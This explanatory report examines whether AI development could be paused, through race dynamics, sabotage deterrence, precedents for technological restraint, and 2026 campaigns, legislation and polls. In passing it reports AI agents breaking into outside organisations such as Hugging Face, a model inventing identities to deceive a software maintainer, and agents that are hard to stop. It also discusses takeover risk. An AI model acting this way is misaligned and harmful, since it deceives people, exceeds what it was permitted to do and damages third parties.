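### Would companies stop, or would the work move?

Companies face the same dilemma, but a government can solve it within its borders with a law that binds them all. Without such a law, a conditional offer to pause, such as Anthropic's, needs a limit that each company can verify the others are following.

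OpenAI's Pachocki proposes that developers measure progress by comparing their models' perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. OpenAI published its own figures, although competitors can use them to judge its progress, and Altman hopes the industry can agree on common limits.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes this but points out that perplexity measures only pretraining. OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. In that time the company made most of its progress through post-training and by teaching models to reason. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of it. The measure also depends on how a developer divides text into units and on the data it uses, which makes comparisons between companies difficult.

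If only some developers stop, their work may move to less careful ones. Suppose a careful company would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it built superintelligence first, and a careless one would have a 15% chance. If the careful company is ahead and drops out, the risk rises unless safety research in the time gained cuts the careless company's risk from 15% to 5% or less.

According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026 because of a vulnerability. Anthropic had to switch them off for every customer, and said that people could already reproduce the vulnerability in competitors' systems. The government stopped one company quickly, but this did not remove the danger.

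The displacement argument is also suspiciously convenient, because any developer can use it. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. If every company considers itself the careful one, they all have a reason to continue. Events in 2026 also give little reason to trust companies' judgements of their own care. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they take the danger seriously, but both had models that attacked outside organisations.

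AI development could still move to other countries even if the United States and China both stopped. Scher and colleagues expect that without worldwide enforcement, another country would reach the frontier in perhaps a couple of years. Open-weight models could shorten that time, since anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro starts with a model only about three months behind the best public one. Most countries lack the computing power to train more advanced models, so much would depend on the draft agreement's ban on selling chips to outsiders.

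### What if armies are exempt?

Governments may be least willing to stop the work their armed forces want. If a halt covered companies but exempted the military, a country could move its researchers and chips into a defence programme and say it was complying. Its rival would treat this as racing and probably do the same. The race would continue in secret, with fewer outsiders able to see what was going wrong.

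The understanding that Bessent described doesn't address this problem, because it limits how armies use AI but not what they develop. He said it applies to a "major military operation". The two governments would have to decide which operations are major and what a human must do to count as involved. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is technically involved, but may be unable to judge it.

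The Australian Institute of International Affairs argues that rival armies could keep a rule of human authorisation without trusting each other. An army that lets machines escalate a conflict on their own endangers itself first, so it benefits from the rule whatever its enemy does. This is convincing for accidental wars, but a general who expects the faster side to win may fear defeat more than an accident, and then self-interest no longer supports the rule. The Atlantic Council's Liao told VOA that China's army has sought AI to decide faster than its adversaries.

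### Could the threat of sabotage replace a treaty?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, describes how countries could restrain rivals without their agreement. If one country tried to gain a decisive lead through AI, others would sabotage its project. They could start with spying and hidden cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and escalate as far as bombing data centres. The three call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes relations between the major powers, because large AI projects are hard to protect.

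In the game, sabotage could deter a government even if warnings about AI had not persuaded it. At a 2% risk, a country that races alone can expect to gain 3 points. If sabotage would instead leave it 3 points worse off, it can expect to lose by racing once the chance of successful sabotage is above 50%. Fear of a dominant rival is enough to motivate sabotage, even if the saboteur does not fear misaligned AI.

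The threat of attack works only if rivals can see what they are supposed to prevent. Satellites can spot a huge data centre, but not a sudden improvement in algorithms. Governments would also have to agree, at least tacitly, on how much progress is too much. If the line is unclear, a country may cross it without meaning to, or attack a project that posed no danger.

Another problem is that AI agents now attack organisations without orders. If American agents broke into a Chinese company as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, China could easily mistake this for deliberate sabotage and retaliate. The incident channel agreed in September could prevent such a mistake if the developer notices what its agents are doing in time and China believes the explanation. The two countries' armed forces are still making only slow progress towards a more basic agreement on preventing accidents, according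 to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

Enforcing a treaty could also require force. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, then let members disrupt a forbidden project by other means. Yudkowsky and Soares say on their website that military force may be necessary against a country that refuses to stop, and that even war would be justified to save humanity. They recommend making the threat very clear so that nobody has to carry it out. They cite the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

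That precedent looks worse now than when the strike took place. The limited strike did not settle the dispute, even though Iran had no nuclear weapons. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. By November, according to *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026), the conflict had become a frozen war with rival blockades around the Strait of Hormuz.

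China has more than 600 nuclear warheads, and the United States has thousands. A coalition led by both might be able to force a smaller country to close a data centre. But nobody could force China or the United States to close one without risking nuclear war, so a worldwide halt is possible only if both governments want it.

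## Have societies held back other dangerous technologies?

Governments and scientists have held back several dangerous technologies, some for decades. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that people often forgo valuable technologies out of concern for safety or ethics, although many people assume that anything that can exist will be built. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though the infection kills 500,000 people a year worldwide. Economic incentives can also be weaker than they look. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

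Stopping a vaccine trial is much easier than stopping an arms race, so weapons provide a harder test.

### Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. It recognises five nuclear powers, all of which had tested a bomb before 1967, and the other parties promise not to acquire one. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure nuclear material at civilian sites and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved it between visits.

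In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today only nine do. The annotated draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) generally gets credit for keeping the number down. American promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan also helped, because they reduced those countries' need for their own bombs. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and North Korea left it in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

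Inspections work best at sites that a government has declared. Iraq belonged to the NPT in the 1980s while it secretly worked on a bomb, and inspectors learned how far it had got only after the 1991 Gulf War. Iran has not let inspectors into the nuclear sites that the United States bombed in June 2025, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). The NPT review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without agreement.

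The NPT is also a weaker precedent for an AI halt than it first appears. An AI halt would have to begin with the leaders in AI, but the NPT let the leading nuclear powers keep their weapons and asked most other countries to forgo weapons they did not have. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia still held about 90% of the world's 12,241 warheads in January 2025, and that the last treaty limiting their arsenals expired in February 2026.

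The Chemical Weapons Convention required even the countries that led in chemical weapons to disarm. It took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. Inspectors watched members destroy their declared stockpiles, and the United States was the last to finish, in 2023. Inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants. The convention has not ended chemical attacks. Syria joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus, but investigators later found that its air force had kept using sarin and chlorine.

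This convention was easier to accept than a halt on AI would be, for two reasons. Gas is a poor weapon against troops with masks and protective suits, so the great powers gave up little military strength. Chemical companies could tolerate inspections because they earned their money from products other than weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it, then built a secret network of institutes, many of them officially civilian, that employed tens of thousands of people. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. The outside world learned the scale of the programme from scientists who defected, beginning in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted that it existed in 1992.

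A ban on biological weapons is hard to verify because a laboratory can use much of the same equipment to make vaccines or weapons. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspections would catch cheats and feared that they would expose commercial secrets. A secret AI project might be as hard to identify if it used the same chips as an ordinary data centre.

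### When scientists stopped first

In July 1974 a group of leading biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. Nobody inspected laboratories to enforce the moratorium, but few scientists could do the work, and no one is known to have broken it.

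The pause on recombinant DNA research lasted only about seven months. At a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 1975, scientists agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. Experiments that seemed more dangerous needed stronger containment, and a few remained off limits. The US government made similar rules a condition of its research grants in 1976, then relaxed them as experience showed that the danger was smaller than scientists had feared. The pause succeeded, but the scientists knew what they needed to work out and had a plan for starting again. AI developers have no agreed test of safety and no equivalent of a sealed laboratory that they trust.

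Societies have held back heritable human gene editing for longer. An edit to an embryo can pass to all of a person's descendants. Many countries forbid doctors to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though no worldwide treaty does. Hospitals and ethics committees are supposed to enforce the rules, but they failed in China in 2018, when the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to resist HIV. A court found that he had forged ethics review documents and sentenced him to three years in prison.

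The world learned of the breach only after the first two children were born. But other scientists condemned He Jiankui rather than trying to catch up with him, and no similar births are known to have followed. Grace finds this restraint notable because countries maintain it without much explicit coordination, even though genetic enhancement might make them more competitive. The case also shows the limits of punishing offenders afterwards. The experiment affected three children, whereas imprisoning those responsible for an AI takeover would not remedy it.

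Mirror bacteria are the most useful recent case because scientists called for restraint before anyone had made one. Many molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but natural organisms use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems, the viruses that attack bacteria, and most antibiotics depend on molecular shape, so they might not work against it. *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), from the World Health Organization (WHO), warns that such bacteria could cause catastrophic harm to people, animals and plants.

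In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries argued that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be exceptionally dangerous. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that two of the scientists were Nobel laureates. Several had seen making such organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. But the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington told Scientific American, in *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that mirror bacteria would compete badly with natural ones and probably not survive well.

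In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. The policy acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would require a new law.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, this restraint has two advantages that were missing in the history of nuclear weapons. Nobody has yet built a mirror bacterium, and having one would bring little benefit. The WHO says chemists could probably make enough useful mirror molecules, such as long-lasting drugs, without one. In the earlier race game, this means the prize for racing alone is close to zero, so stopping is better even if the rival continues.

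Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, recommend that the United States commit not to make mirror life, even if it suspects others of trying. They want it to work openly with China, and warn that secrecy or working only with allies could provoke the race the strategy is meant to prevent. They also think action must come before the first organism exists, since containment may be impossible by then. Advocates of an AI halt make the same argument about superintelligence, but superintelligence could bring enormous benefits if it is safe.

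### Encryption and stem cells

In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad. Supporters later printed its code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer.

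Under U.S. export controls, American companies had to weaken the encryption they sold overseas. It often used keys so short that in 1995 a French student broke one in eight days. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000. They had slowed the spread of good encryption without keeping it from determined users. They also left people less safe than no restriction would have, because attackers could still force many websites to use the old, short keys, as researchers found in 2015.

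The limits on stem-cell research were narrower. In 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding to existing lines of embryonic stem cells, because making new ones destroyed embryos. Private and state-funded work remained legal. California's voters approved $3 billion for it in 2004, and research continued in countries such as Britain and Singapore. President Barack Obama lifted the restriction in 2009. By then scientists in Japan had found a way to make similar cells from adult tissue, which reduced the need for embryos.

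Bush's policy slowed and moved research rather than stopping it, but it was never a ban, so it is weak evidence of how a ban would have worked. The new American rule on mirror bacteria is not a ban either, but that matters less because California is unlikely to spend $3 billion on an organism with no obvious use.

### Do people remember only the failures?

Famous cases may make restraint look rarer than it is. The nuclear arms race is well known, but few people know that the physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb, never built, that would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives this example in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). He argues that people underestimate restraint because they remember existing weapons better than abandoned plans. They may also assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have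 worked. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment.

But people who look for cases of restraint can also overcount them. Some technologies that seem to have been held back were merely expensive or useless, and Maas says that many of his cases need more study. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for instance, were both dangerous and costly, so it is hard to know how much caution contributed to their abandonment.

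Counting every attempt at one technology avoids some of this bias. By Maas's count, governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes. Nine countries have the weapons now, and South Africa built some before dismantling them, so roughly seven in ten programmes never produced a bomb. This is a much better record than the story of the arms race suggests, although these governments stopped for various reasons.

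In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa describes how opposition limited three technologies with large potential gains: nuclear power, trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines, and geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Geoengineering might cost $1–10 billion a year and prevent $1–10 trillion of damage, yet no country has deployed it, and opposition from climate scientists and campaigners has prevented most research.

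His explanation is that people who defy a strong norm can lose their reputation as well as money. Regulators also get blame for approving something harmful but little credit for approving something good. However, he says the main reason to doubt these cases is that it is unclear who could have collected the gains. A cooler planet would benefit everyone, whether or not they had paid for it, whereas a company that builds a better AI model can charge for it.

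### How does AI compare?

Training a frontier model requires scarce equipment in large buildings, so at that stage AI resembles nuclear material. Once trained, the model is a file that people can copy, like software. The table compares AI with the clearest success and the clearest failure in holding back a technology, on the conditions that seem to have mattered most.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Encryption | AI in December 2026 |
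|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Yes | No | Yes for advanced chips, no for open-weight models |
| Visible facilities | Mostly | No | Yes for the largest training runs, no for small clusters |
| Low commercial value | Yes for bombs, no for nuclear power | No | No |
| Agreement among experts | Broad agreement on the danger | Most opposed the controls | Divided |
| A clear line | Yes: a nuclear explosion | Partly: the length of a key | No |
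| A frightening event | Hiroshima | None | Attacks by AI agents, but no mass deaths |

AI's commercial value is the greatest obstacle to restraining it. Maas observes that restraint came more easily when a technology needed many years of work before it could earn any money. AI companies can sell each model and use the income to build the next. Some countries have given up profitable technologies, but worldwide stops are much rarer. Italy gave up nuclear power, for example, while France kept its reactors.

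The best counterexample is the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damaged the ozone layer. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists them as a possible case of restraint that it has not investigated. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production and eventually banned the chemicals worldwide, but manufacturers had substitutes to sell. This suggests that a ban on superintelligence would be easier to accept if companies could keep selling less capable AI. The temptation to build superintelligence would remain, though, if it could do far more.

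Experts agree less about AI than they did about mirror bacteria, although agreement has grown. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. They asked for the ability to slow down, not for a halt. Their companies kept training new models, whereas Berg and his colleagues postponed their own experiments.

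A small field can also enforce a norm more easily than a large one. Korzekwa notes that geoengineering research was taboo until the editor of a major climate journal broke with the norm. The number of papers then rose more than twentyfold in two years. The AI field is far too large for a few respected scientists to keep a subject off limits.

Restrictions on AI are harder to enforce without a clear line between permitted and forbidden development. A pregnancy with an edited embryo either exists or does not, and a reactor is recognisable long before it is finished. But it can be difficult to tell whether a data centre is training an AI model or updating a search engine, and a limit on training compute is only a rough substitute for a clear line. Biologists working on mirror life face a milder version of this problem. According to the WHO, some want to forbid mirror ribosomes, mirror-image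 versions of the molecular machines that make proteins, because they think waiting for a complete mirror bacterium would be too late.

A disaster might change governments' minds, as Hiroshima and the nuclear crises that followed helped to do. But a disaster is not essential, since the warnings about mirror bacteria came from analysis alone. It is also hard to predict how people would respond to one. Korzekwa says the Chernobyl accident was a strong reason to build safer reactors, but much of the public concluded that there should be no reactors at all. An AI accident could just as easily lead to a ban on the wrong systems.

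Even restraint as successful as the NPT might not be enough. Two nuclear power plants are about twice as dangerous as one, so preventing most of them removes most of the risk. For a takeover, a single system might be enough. Suppose that every developer capable of building superintelligence independently has a 95% chance of keeping to a halt. With five such developers, the chance that all of them comply is

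0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

With fifty developers, it falls to 8%. These figures are not forecasts, because real developers influence one another and inspectors might stop a developer that cheats in time. But they show why the number of capable developers matters so much, and why a halt would become more fragile as chips and methods spread.

Temporary restraint can still have value. Grace criticises the assumption that if people cannot stop AI forever, they might as well not delay it at all. A halt that broke down after ten years could have gained time for alignment research.

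## What has opposition to AI achieved so far?

Opponents of advanced AI have campaigned for a pause since 2023. By December 2026 they had the attention of presidents, legislators and many of the people who build AI. But neither the United States nor China had passed a law that stops anyone from training a more capable model.

### Letters and pledges

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the letter calling for a six-month pause. FLI wanted all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio and Musk. No laboratory paused in response. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but the company went on improving GPT-4. Musk founded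 his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

The letter probably had more effect on governments. In November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety and set up the institute now known as AISI. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the letter, because ChatGPT had come out only a year before and would have worried politicians anyway.

In October 2025 FLI went further, publishing a statement that called for a ban on superintelligence until there was public support and a scientific consensus on safety. Its signers included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Again no laboratory stopped, but the U.S. Senate's draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) quotes both the letter and the statement among its reasons for halting the construction of data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the bill on 25 March,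 and the U.S. Senate (2026) referred it to a committee. Congress has not passed it.

In 2025, protests outside AI companies' offices had no visible effect on the companies' plans. About 60 people gathered at Google DeepMind's London office in June, and hunger strikers sat outside DeepMind and Anthropic in September.

The companies had meanwhile made promises of their own, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders collected in a press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. In 2023 Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the models outpaced its safeguards. In 2025 Meta said it would "stop development" of systems it could not operate safely, and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" of such systems.

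Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment in February 2026, leaving only its conditional offer to pause. In the race game, a company that doubts its rivals will stop would be expected to do this. Sanders's office says none of the three companies has taken meaningful steps to honour its words. That is too harsh on OpenAI, which had paused some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face, though on its own terms. But Anthropic's change of policy shows that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise before outsiders have any way to enforce it.

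### The summer of 2026

A US government order led Anthropic to take two frontier models offline in June 2026, but the order was not a response to campaigners' calls for a pause. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes the events. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with filters that passed risky requests to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and infrastructure. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

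The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known. It trained a new filter to block the method, and the models were available worldwide again by 1 July. Later that month OpenAI released GPT-5.6, which it had delayed under protest at the government's request.

The directive shows that the US government can interrupt a leading company within hours. But it is a poor template for halting AI development, because it restricted who could use two finished models and set no limit on training new ones. The government has also never published the directive or stated its legal basis. In an executive order signed a week earlier, Trump had expressly declined to authorise compulsory approval of new models.

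Few laws elsewhere would do better. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. Perez also had two language models classify about 1,200 incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of them nobody had stopped the system. When the system was an agent, the main obstacle to stopping it was usually technical rather than legal, so new legal powers alone would not be enough.

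The attack on Hugging Face in July shifted opinion inside the industry. Days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of frontier AI companies appealed for the ability to pace AI research. The signers included Amodei, Pachocki and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. This group was much harder to dismiss than the signers of 2023, since many of its members would have to carry out any slowdown. In September the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's plan for pacing on the day he published it.

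The companies changed their language more than their behaviour. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the same day Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban.

### What happened at the United Nations?

World leaders discussed the subject when the UN General Assembly opened later that month. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) is FLI's account of the week. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". Finland and Norway led 22 countries in declaring that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council.

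Three years earlier, a call for pacing from the head of the UN would have been remarkable. But a declaration can't stop AI training, and the United States, which has the most computing power, was opposed. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Trump told the assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He meant AI in general, and he ordered his officials to use the word that way too. If the official American meaning of "superintelligence" expands to include ordinary software such as spam filters, a treaty banning superintelligence will be harder to negotiate.

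Some governments also took positions that seemed to conflict. On 1 and 2 September, all members of the G20, the group of the largest economies, endorsed principles that advise against creating new regulators for AI, according to Forkast. France belongs to the G20, yet its president, Emmanuel Macron, pressed for stronger controls at the UN three weeks later. The two positions are compatible if existing regulators enforce the controls, but neither amounts to support for halting AI development.

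### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most complete attempt to turn opposition into law is the bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They introduced it on 23 September 2026. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes that it had no number that afternoon, but it is now S. 5493. MeriTalk and others say that Sanders introduced it on 3 September, but his own press release of that day calls it "forthcoming".

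The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, which it defines in two ways. The first compares a system with people, and the sponsors tightened it between the two dates. The second covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This second definition is very close to the one in the draft treaty on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, so campaigners' ideas have reached legislators even though their demands have not succeeded.

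A separate part would pause work on "advanced" AI, which Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. That is ten times the cap in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department. They would submit their plans before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it.

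This gives the pause a condition for ending, which the 2023 letter's six months lacked, but the condition is bureaucratic, and the rules could be in place before anyone has solved alignment. A president who disliked the pause could staff the department quickly and approve weak rules. A Congress that refused to pay for the staff could extend the pause indefinitely without voting to do so.

People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could dissolve companies that broke them, which the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". The sponsors say the prison term is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and the United States would seek agreements to prevent one anywhere in the world. The pause at home would not depend on such agreements, although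 Casar says some people in the industry wanted it to.

### Would the bill ban existing models?

Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, issued on 3 September, described a ban that would probably have covered models already on sale. It applied to any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Matching people across a broad range of tasks was enough, and by then public models could write software, prove theorems and answer questions in most academic subjects at least as well as most people.

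The definition in the bill as introduced is considerably stricter. A system must exceed human performance across most domains, according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Even so, a 20-year sentence could depend on which humans current models are compared with. A prosecutor might have a case if the comparison were with an average adult, but not if it were with specialists, since OpenAI's agents still often fail at the company's everyday research tasks.

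Townhall's *Bernie Sanders’ War on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign* (2026) objects that even the software in ordinary smartphones might qualify. This is an exaggeration under either version. A calculator, for example, beats everyone at arithmetic but does nothing else.

A different clause is much more likely to cover existing models. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill would ban superintelligence and also systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The first of the six characteristics is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include systems' ability to deceive people, to modify their own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

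Claude already leads part of Anthropic's model research, and Mythos 5 invented identities to deceive a software maintainer. The sponsors say that today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". On a plain reading, the bill would therefore outlaw several of the best models in use. It would ban possessing or funding such systems as well as building them, so it could also apply to someone who had downloaded an open-weight model with one of the traits. Reason adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations, not just deliberate ones.

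The clause has a sensible basis, because any ban on superintelligence has to stop development at some earlier point, and dangerous abilities mark that point more directly than training compute does. But existing models already have the traits it describes, so the bill would take away services that people use now. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs. A narrower clause that let companies keep existing models under supervision but forbade stronger ones would fit that aim better.

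Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence has little chance of passing in its current form. The Associated Press gave it long odds in a Republican Congress, in a report the Los Angeles Times ran as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants the United States and China to reach an enforceable deal, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". After the Democrats won the November midterms, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority for the new Congress and that some Republicans might support it.

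A member of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, and Britain has a parallel campaign for a ban on superintelligence. ControlAI, Miotti's organisation, is working with legislators in several countries, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

### Votes against data centres

Opponents of AI have had their clearest victories in local elections. On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. Political Wire reported that voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B, a news outlet that covers Black communities.

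These voters were mostly not trying to prevent a machine takeover. Capital B found that opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 53% of Americans said they were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier.

Local opposition to data centres can work whatever its supporters' motives, but it is poorly targeted at preventing a takeover. A company refused a site in one town can build in another, or abroad. Local rules also don't distinguish data centres that serve customers from those that train frontier models. If refusals became common enough to slow the growth of computing power nationally, they would slow AI progress too, and might leave less of a computing overhang than a ban on training alone. They would also raise the price of ordinary AI services and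 force companies short of chips to choose between safety research and their next model.

The votes matter politically because they show that a candidate can now oppose part of the AI industry and expect to win, which was far from clear in 2023. Before the votes, several possible 2028 presidential candidates had already put forward plans. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland proposed regulation, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies.

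### A statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Hendrycks runs, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and they cited the pledge it had dropped in February. Within a week they counted over 1,000 signatures, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

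The criticism is fair regarding the pledge. But the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, so they cannot all have wanted Anthropic to stop. The Next Web noted that the statement appeared as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The statement could strengthen oversight if it makes investors ask harder questions. Other companies could also conclude from it that making no promise is safer than making one and withdrawing it.

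### What do polls show about a pause?

Americans tell pollsters that they want AI to develop more carefully, but the questions differ a good deal.

| Poll of Americans | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Do you support or oppose a pause on AI research? | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| Gallup, 2025 | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or speed AI up even if that means fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% speed up |
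| FLI, 2025 | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% as fast as possible |

The 64% that campaigners often cite combines people who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe with people who never want it. The survey question also leaves out the downsides of waiting, such as later medical treatments or a Chinese lead. Gallup's question does mention a downside and still finds a large majority, though for rules rather than a halt. When Rethink Priorities asked directly about a pause, only about half of respondents supported it. That was before models had attacked anyone, so support may be higher now.

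None of these polls measures how much people care. Someone may tell a pollster they favour a pause and then vote based on rents or wages. The ballot measures are stronger evidence of commitment, but they were about buildings in the voters' own neighbourhoods.

### How can campaigning misfire?

Bostrom, who supports neither a permanent halt nor rushing ahead, lists several ways campaigning for a pause could do harm. Campaigners may lose credibility if no disaster comes, get poor rules passed, make the issue partisan, or encourage extremists.

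People who warn of unlikely events are likely to lose credibility, even when the warning is justified. If the risk of a catastrophe is 5%, they have a 95% chance of looking wrong. The 2023 letter was vulnerable to this because laboratories trained many models beyond GPT-4 and civilisation continued. Townhall calls such warnings a marketing pitch, since a product that might end the world must be powerful, and names Delangue and Nvidia's Huang among those who agree. Weeks later, Delangue asked for international cooperation on AI at the Security Council. The incidents of 2026 restored much of the campaigners' lost credibility, but those who say AI may wipe out humanity in the near future risk losing it again.

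Campaigners have got hardly any national rules passed, so the evidence on poor rules comes mostly from drafts. The precursor clause in the Sanders-Casar bill is an example of what could go wrong. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a conservative commentary, accepts that the dangers "deserve to be taken seriously" but expects politicians to misuse a department that could decide which AI systems may exist. The June directive makes such misuse easier to believe, because officials used a power over exports to shut down a product at home without publicly explaining why.

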